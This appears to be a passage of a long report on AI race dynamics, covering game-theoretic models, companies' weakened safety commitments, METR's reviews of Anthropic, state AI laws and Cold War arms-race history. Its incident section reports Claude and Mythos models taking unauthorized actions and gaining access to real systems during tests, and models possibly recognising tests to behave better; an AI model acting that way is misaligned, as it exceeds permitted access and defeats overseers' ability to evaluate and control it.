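The contest also matters less when the risk is lower. It accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule in the main case and 44 percent in the milder one. These figures are averages of two calculations, one that removes the contest first and one that removes the shared-risk problem first. The order affects the result because each problem makes the other worse. If racing carried less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, impatience and shared risk alone would push companies past the assumed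 50 percent.

In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four, even though Gan assumes that extra companies add no danger at a given pace.

#### Restraint, safety budgets and open source

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes make everyone safer by credibly promising to go slowly, since its rivals should then slow down as well. In Gan's figures, though, if one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace alone, the others reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. When a company slows down only slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

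Compulsory spending on safety helps, but companies offset part of the benefit. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research and none into serving customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety budget would reduce it to 4.1 percent. Gan expects that the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

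Gan's most surprising result is about open source: if every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. So the result is better evidence of how much the hope of a private lead drives the race than of what open-source AI would do in practice.

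### When fear of disaster stops a race

In the models of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies may keep racing no matter how dangerous AGI becomes. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that enough danger can stop a race if companies can watch each other and change speed at any time.

Their model has two companies. Safety advances by itself at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can develop AI. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's AI is ahead of safety, and it may become more likely as the distance grows. Improving its own AI raises a company's profits at a rate α, and improvements in its rival's AI lower them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on λ, the average danger of racing:

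- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race. They cannot sustain "pacing", in which both advance only as fast as safety does.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and endless racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, for instance, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raised *g* to 0.75, the thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Companies would then give up less growth by waiting for safety, so a smaller danger would be enough to make them wait.

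Great danger can stop this race because the danger comes from whichever company is in front, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows down. In Tan's model, however, a pause achieves nothing because the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. Real companies could be in either position, since pausing gains a useful amount of time if the leader is a year ahead but not if it is two weeks ahead.

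Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company that broke an agreement could build up a lead before its rival noticed. When the danger is between the two thresholds, pacing lasts only if the rival would notice soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Bringing in such evaluators is also the first step in Amodei's plan.

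Distrust can also keep companies racing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why two companies with that preference might still fail to stop. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each company suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. If trust is low enough, they race until a disaster occurs. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never.

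For companies that only partly trust each other, a slight improvement in monitoring could be worse than no improvement. If a company knows it will soon learn of its rival's decision to stop, it may prefer to keep going and let the rival stop first. Stopping without waiting becomes the better choice only when companies learn of each other's decisions even faster.

### Short timelines

Companies may not calculate as carefully as these models require. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whatever has worked well for others. Developers who skip precautions save money and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start out careful and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

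When a race can be won in a few rounds, the prize is worth more than everything a developer earns along the way. Suppose that careless developers in such a race move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If carelessness carries more than a 33 percent chance of disaster, developers as a group do better when everyone is careful. But careful behaviour spreads only if the chance is above 78 percent. Between those two levels, carelessness spreads even though it leaves developers worse off on average. In simulations, careless developers made up 81 percent of the population at a 75 percent risk and disappeared at 90 percent.

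For a developer moving *s* times as fast as a careful one, the two risk thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm when the risk is below the lower threshold, because speed is then worth the danger. But they judge outcomes by developers' average payoff. A government that also counted the harm to everyone else would want precautions at much lower levels of risk.

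When victory is far away, careless developers are much less successful. At the same 75 percent risk, they made up at most a fifth of the population, partly because developers who respond to carelessness by becoming careless themselves have time to make it unprofitable. Similarly, the threat of punishment in RAND's repeated game weakens as AGI approaches. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that AGI is imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions. If so, the recent forecasts for 2027 might make AI more dangerous if people believe them, even if they turn out to be wrong.

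### Do speed and safety really compete?

All these models include some trade-off between speed and safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety takes a unit off a team's score. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed and safety draw on the same budget, and in the evolutionary model careless developers are faster by assumption. If precautions reduced speed only slightly or not at all, most of the danger in these models would disappear.

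Gan, like Fudenberg and Koh, describes a conflict over time rather than money. Safety researchers need months or years to learn how to control more capable AI, and a race gives them less time. Showing that safety work is cheap would not answer this concern, but showing that researchers can learn faster, perhaps by using AI themselves, would help more.

A common reply is that safety is part of what makes a product good. Training a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues note that θ in their model could be close to zero or even negative where the market rewards only safe systems. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe.

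*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) develops the reply into a separate model. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on preventing such errors than would be best for their combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. In Gan's model, the same desire to take rivals' business makes companies rush instead.

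The developer that supplies the model may still invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the benefit its customers get from a safer model. A legal minimum standard would increase this investment. But a very strict one would reduce profits, and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, but that frontier developers neglect research into unlikely catastrophes. Companies have less reason to prevent a harm if it is rare, falls mostly on people who are not their customers, or would be so large that they could never pay for it.

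Safety work that improves products can also speed up the race. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, companies go faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. Some of the most important safety work also does not make products more attractive to customers. A travel agency will soon drop a chatbot that misstates its refund policy, but it cannot tell whether the underlying model would resist human control if it became much more capable. A developer that delayed a release for a year to find out would not have a better chatbot to sell the agency, and might have lost the agency's business to a competitor by then.

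## Have AI companies cut safety work because of competition?

Competition has led AI companies to weaken some of their safety promises. The clearest case is Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave up its commitment to pause and cited its competitors as part of the reason. The evidence that competition has shortened testing is weaker, because it comes mostly from unnamed staff and OpenAI disputes it. But companies have also held back or restricted several models for safety reasons. Neither the White House's agreement with the companies nor the state laws passed so far limit how fast companies may develop AI.

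### Early promises and complaints

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with a careful rival that shared its values if that rival was close to building AGI. The promise would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, and it planned to settle the details case by case, so outsiders would find it hard to show that it had broken the promise.

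Staff began to complain publicly in 2024. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In July the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed employees, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff.

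Tan treats the 2024 resignations as evidence that developers were giving up safety to win the race to AGI. Leike made the narrower complaint that his company was neglecting safety research in favour of products, which a company can do even if it has no close rival.

### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The sources blamed competition. They said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a new model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

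OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true, because automated tests can repeat familiar checks in hours, while people may still need weeks to think of new ways to misuse a model. METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools. Its statement supports the claim that some outside testers had little time, but doesn't show why.

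Several companies also published safety documents late or not at all. These documents, often called model cards or system cards, describe how a developer tested a model and what it found.

| Developer | What happened in 2025 | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental, and Google had already tested the model |
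| OpenAI | Released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI | Missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without a model card | xAI published both documents in August |

A late safety report is weaker evidence of reduced safety work than a short testing period, because a company can test a model carefully and write up the results slowly. The delay still matters, because outsiders cannot check the tests before people start using the model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. They worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing.

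### A clause about careless rivals

A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If it follows these rules, the public will know when it has used the clause.

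The clause assumes that a safeguard does less good when a similar model is available without it. Suppose a competitor's chatbot already gives anyone detailed help with making a biological weapon. If ChatGPT refuses to help, a determined attacker will use the competitor's chatbot instead. But a second unprotected model could still help someone who cannot get the first one to work, and its maker might have far more users. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all the others.

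Anthropic made such an exception before OpenAI did. Its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to create a serious risk without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. These clauses are direct evidence that companies consider competitors when they set safety rules, but they don't show that either company has yet weakened a safeguard for that reason.

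### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

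Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine, saying he thought that stopping would not help anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

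A senior executive named competition as a reason for a particular change, which is much better evidence than an outsider's guess. Anthropic also gave other reasons: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and companies might be unable to achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help. Anthropic might therefore have revised the promise even in a less competitive market, though perhaps not as much.

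The new policy is stricter in some ways, including regular public reports on risk. But the condition for a delay is hardest to meet when the race is close, because a company that is level with two others cannot confidently call itself the leader, however dangerous it thinks the next model will be.

OpenAI's position also became less clear that spring. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not repeat the promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but OpenAI did not announce that it had withdrawn the promise, and the 2018 charter was still on its website in June.

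Changes in OpenAI's mission statement are weaker evidence. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in the company's tax filings and finds that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. But the shorter wording closely matches the mission in the 2018 charter, which also leaves out the word. The filing may show a change of emphasis, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI tests its models.

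### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed releases for safety. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared misuse. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but says it taught the company to release AI gradually and learn from each step. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in 2023. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. It released the model less than a month later.

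Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company later said it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. By then ChatGPT had become famous, so Anthropic probably gave up a considerable commercial advantage. Holding Claude back did not prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

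The most important recent case is Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations a preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. It did not offer that version to the general public. Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models. Only organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Fable 5.2. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is a different matter, because government export controls forced it.

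Developers also reacted to accidents last summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

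Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. This training, which rewards a model for successful results such as working code, has become a major source of new abilities, so slowing it puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Companies evidently do not always put competition ahead of safety, at least after something has visibly gone wrong.

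### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Conduct that looks cautious may still be inadequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) found a low risk that the models the company had in July would cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. This finding depends on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic acknowledged that the models might recognize tests more often than it believed, and so behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

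METR published a review of this part of the report in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

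Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions at its request.

METR had much more access for a second review, of the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which the company had revised since its previous report. Revising a threshold can correct a bad definition, but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is keeping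 to its original standard.

Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has itself disclosed the ties. Its October review, published a month after Gyges's article, shows that METR is willing to criticize Anthropic publicly, but it still cannot order the company to delay a model.

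The reviews do not examine whether competition caused the weaknesses they found. Their main warning is that if Anthropic's models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they will become less safe as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Competition increases this risk by leaving less time between generations of models.

### Why timing alone doesn't prove the cause

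AI companies face competition all the time, so almost any change in their safety policies will come soon after a rival's success. For example, OpenAI revised its framework three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, but it might have been planning the revision for a year, so the timing alone doesn't show that DeepSeek prompted it.

The timing of Anthropic's policy change could mislead people about its cause. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on the same day that the Pentagon was pressing it to relax its limits on military use, and some observers suspected a connection. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that there was none, and Kaplan attributed the change to competitors and the pace of AI.

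Technical progress can also make the race closer and testing worse. As models learn to work for hours without supervision, they need longer and more expensive tests. Better models attract customers and investors, which brings in competitors. Testing could then fall behind even if no executive decided to skip tests because of a rival.

The same caution applies when companies behave well. A developer might restrict a model because the model is dangerous, because the company lacks the chips to serve everyone, or because exclusivity attracts attention. The date of the restriction is not enough to establish which reason applied.

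A better test would compare similar projects that face different amounts of competition. That is hard in frontier AI, which has only a few developers, all of whom want to stay near the front. The comparison is easier to make in biology.

### Evidence from protein research

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They compete to publish first and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive includes objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can show. This makes it possible to measure how rushing affects the quality of the work, which is rare in research.

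Hill and Stein first estimated each protein's "potential", meaning how often other scientists would probably cite a paper on its structure. They used only facts that researchers could know beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with others near the bottom (the 10th), in a sample of 20,434. Outside a set of special public projects, the high-potential structures:

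- were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race, with the chance rising from about 6 to 10 percent;
- took about two and a half months less to complete;
- scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one at the 24th percentile.

Even if important proteins are harder to study, this probably explains little of the effect on quality. The effect shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for molecule size, which strongly predicts difficulty. They also found lower quality when the same senior scientist worked on a more important protein, so careless scientists choosing famous projects could not fully explain the result.

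Their best comparison uses structural-genomics groups, public projects whose scientists set out to map many kinds of proteins and had less to gain from being first. These groups published papers on about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other laboratories. The two kinds of scientist did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but those at the other laboratories, who needed to publish first, did worse on important ones.

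Hill and Stein subtract the pattern in the public groups to remove the effect of any hidden difficulty that both kinds of laboratory faced. They estimate that competition shortened work on high-potential structures by over four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure down to about the 34th percentile. The estimate could be too low, because the public groups may have felt some competition too. It could also be wrong if important proteins were harder for one kind of laboratory than for the other.

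In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project, after telling each one at random that a competing team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told that competition was very likely planned to take 11 months on average, compared with 17 for the others. They scored only 3.4 percent lower on a combined index of planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened planned projects in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. These answers show only what scientists say they would do, and most of the nearly 100,000 people invited did not reply.

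The experiment also suggests that a cut in testing time can overstate the loss of testing. The biologists spent about a third less time but skipped a much smaller share of their checks. Similarly, an AI company that cuts testing from six months to one week has not necessarily made its tests 96 percent less valuable, especially if it has automated some of them.

Hill and Stein expect similar effects where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, researchers lose a lot by coming second, and more time leads to better work. AI meets the first two conditions. The third depends on whether longer testing finds more problems, as the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests it can. Unlike biologists, AI companies can also lose customers or face lawsuits over a faulty product, which gives them more reason to be careful.

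Haste in AI development could have very different consequences, however. Later protein researchers recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. If an AI system escaped human control, nobody could undo its release by redoing the work. The study is good evidence that competition can make skilled people hurry and do worse work even when they care about quality, but it does not measure how much competition has reduced safety at any AI company.

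### Rules for every company

If competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, one remedy is to require the same caution from everyone. Current measures mostly concern openness and checking.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary agreement, signed in September | Safety controls, internal teams and outside audits | No |
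| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| OpenAI's limits | Proposal | Proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each limit | Yes, if companies adopted it |

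Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Accord uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Accord sets no penalties and, as Gan notes, no limit on speed.

On December 3 the White House set deadlines. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls.

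Cotra argues that discussion of audits is more advanced than the science behind them, because there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with established rules, but an AI auditor who confirms that a company ran the tests it promised may still be unable to say whether a good result means the model is safe. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of their evidence, so that outsiders can work out what the standards should be.

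The state laws are narrower than the Accord in some ways but have legal force. California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer must also publish a safety report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so delays like those of 2025 could now bring a fine. But each company writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes a justification, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

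New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic would earn that much in about 38 minutes at the revenue it reported in February 2026, so fear of embarrassment may matter more than the fine. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

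Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits could slow a company by finding a problem that it feels obliged to fix. They could also make competition safer, because a company has less reason to skip its safety tests if it knows its rivals run theirs. But a developer could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

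### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A developer that reached the limit early would have to wait for it to be raised, which would reduce the reward for rushing.

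Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct words in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The model's perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to fall smoothly as developers use more compute, so a limit based on it would be easy to state in advance.

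Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For instance, a developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly without harming its other skills. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, although people were far better at most other tasks.

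Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at writing software or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed this kind of training after the summer's incidents. A workable limit would have to cover abilities such as programming and hacking directly, using tests that developers could not easily game and outsiders could repeat.

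## What drove the Cold War arms race, and did haste make it less safe?

The United States and the Soviet Union armed partly in response to each other and partly because military services, weapons designers and politicians at home wanted more weapons. American leaders twice raced against threats much smaller than they believed. Haste contributed to several fatal accidents, although official inquiries put more blame on complacency, poor management or faulty design. Both superpowers made some of their technology safer during the race.

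### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, developed the best-known model of an arms race in the years between the world wars. Suppose two similar countries have arms levels *x* and *y*. Each country adds arms in response to its rival's at a rate *a*, and holds back because of the cost of its own at a rate *m*. A standing grievance, *g*, makes each arm even against an unarmed rival. Then

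rate of change of *x* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

rate of change of *y* = *ax* − *my* + *g*.

If *m* is greater than *a*, both countries eventually settle at an arms level of *g*/(*m* − *a*). With *g* and *m* at 1, that level is 2 when *a* is 0.5 and 10 when *a* is 0.9. When *a* exceeds 1, fear outweighs cost and arms grow without limit. Settling old grievances halves the final level if it halves *g*, but it cannot stop a race in which *a* is greater than *m*.

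If the two countries differ, the race still settles down as long as the product of their restraints exceeds the product of their reactions, so one country's weak reaction can offset the other's strong one. For example, if one country's reaction is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5, with *g* and *m* still at 1, they settle at levels of 10 and 6.

Slow information can upset this balance. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) assume that governments respond to both countries' arms levels after a delay. For two similar countries, their formula implies that arms levels settle only if the delay is shorter than π/(2(*m* + *a*)). If *m* is 1 and *a* is 0.5 per year, the limit is just over a year. With a longer delay, the countries keep overshooting and overtake each other by growing margins. An earlier study had put the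 limit three times too high.

Richardson tested his theory on the military budgets of the European alliances from 1909 to 1913 and found a close fit, but he had only four data points. He described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. Governments in the model never anticipate a rival's response or negotiate.

### Pressure from home

Many historians and political scientists think domestic politics explains at least as much of the Cold War build-up. In his farewell address in January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned against the influence of a "military-industrial complex" of armed forces and arms manufacturers. The US Air Force wanted bombers and land-based missiles, the Navy wanted missile submarines, and members of Congress wanted the work for their districts.

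The Soviet Union had no private arms companies, but its rocket design bureaus lobbied for their own projects. In the 1970s the country deployed two similar missiles from competing bureaus, after a dispute so bitter that people in the industry called it a small civil war.

The size of the arsenals also fits Richardson's model poorly. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing for almost two decades. Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut. Warhead counts are an imperfect measure, because the United States was replacing short-range weapons with fewer, more accurate ones. But if the United States had simply been reacting to the Soviet total, it would not have reduced its own stockpile while the Soviet one grew.

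### The bomb Germany was not building

The United States began the Manhattan Project because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They had good reason, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and several leading physicists had stayed in Germany. But by 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and supported only a modest programme of reactor research.

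The Allies did not know this for certain until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos examined captured papers in Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the project the following month because its original purpose was gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to go faster than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test came ten weeks after the surrender.

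By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and officials who had spent nearly $2 billion wanted a result that would justify the expense. Some were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat recalled that General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had said as early as March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Fear of Germany was a reasonable ground for starting the project, but it cannot explain the hurry of 1945. The people running a large project can find new reasons to finish it after the threat that justified it has gone.

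Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* points out that the Second World War would have gone very differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first, but finds it less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos. It had still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during the four years of American monopoly.

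### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

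American intelligence estimates changed dramatically over the next few years:

| Date of estimate | Period it covered | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Some time in 1960 | 100 missiles |
| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 missiles |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers; Air Force intelligence said about 50 |
| October 1963 | The whole deployment of the first Soviet ICBM | 4 launchers, not counting the test range |

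The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could produce and were not a forecast, but that distinction was easy to lose in a political campaign. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the estimates contributed to the scare but denies that they caused it. It attributes the scare to the impression made by Soviet successes and to public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agency was defending its own work, though its estimates were secret and others had made the comparisons.

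Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles. They had decided to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller design. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) shows how new evidence, including the first positive identification of launch sites, corrected the mistake. Soviet strength lay in 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States. This imbalance helps explain why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

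The corrected estimate also predicted 75–125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963. A later estimate, published by the State Department, put the number of operational launchers at 105–120 in October 1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief had dissented, expecting about 250 by mid-1963. The Air Force would operate America's ICBMs, so it had an interest in high estimates, though its analysts may also have sincerely feared missing something.

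The Kennedy administration kept building missiles after discovering that the United States was well ahead, which suggests that fear of Soviet missiles was not the main reason for the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes this number largely to bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. Robert McNamara, defense secretary throughout this period, gave an explanation closer to Richardson's. He said in 1967 that the country would have needed a smaller arsenal if it had known Soviet plans, but had to insure itself against what the Soviet Union might build.

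McNamara's worry had some basis, since the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs around 1970. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that American forecasts of the Soviet missile force had been too low for much of the 1960s. The missile gap is good evidence that rivals can base an arms race on false information, but it does not show that intelligence agencies always exaggerate the threat.

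### The Nedelin disaster

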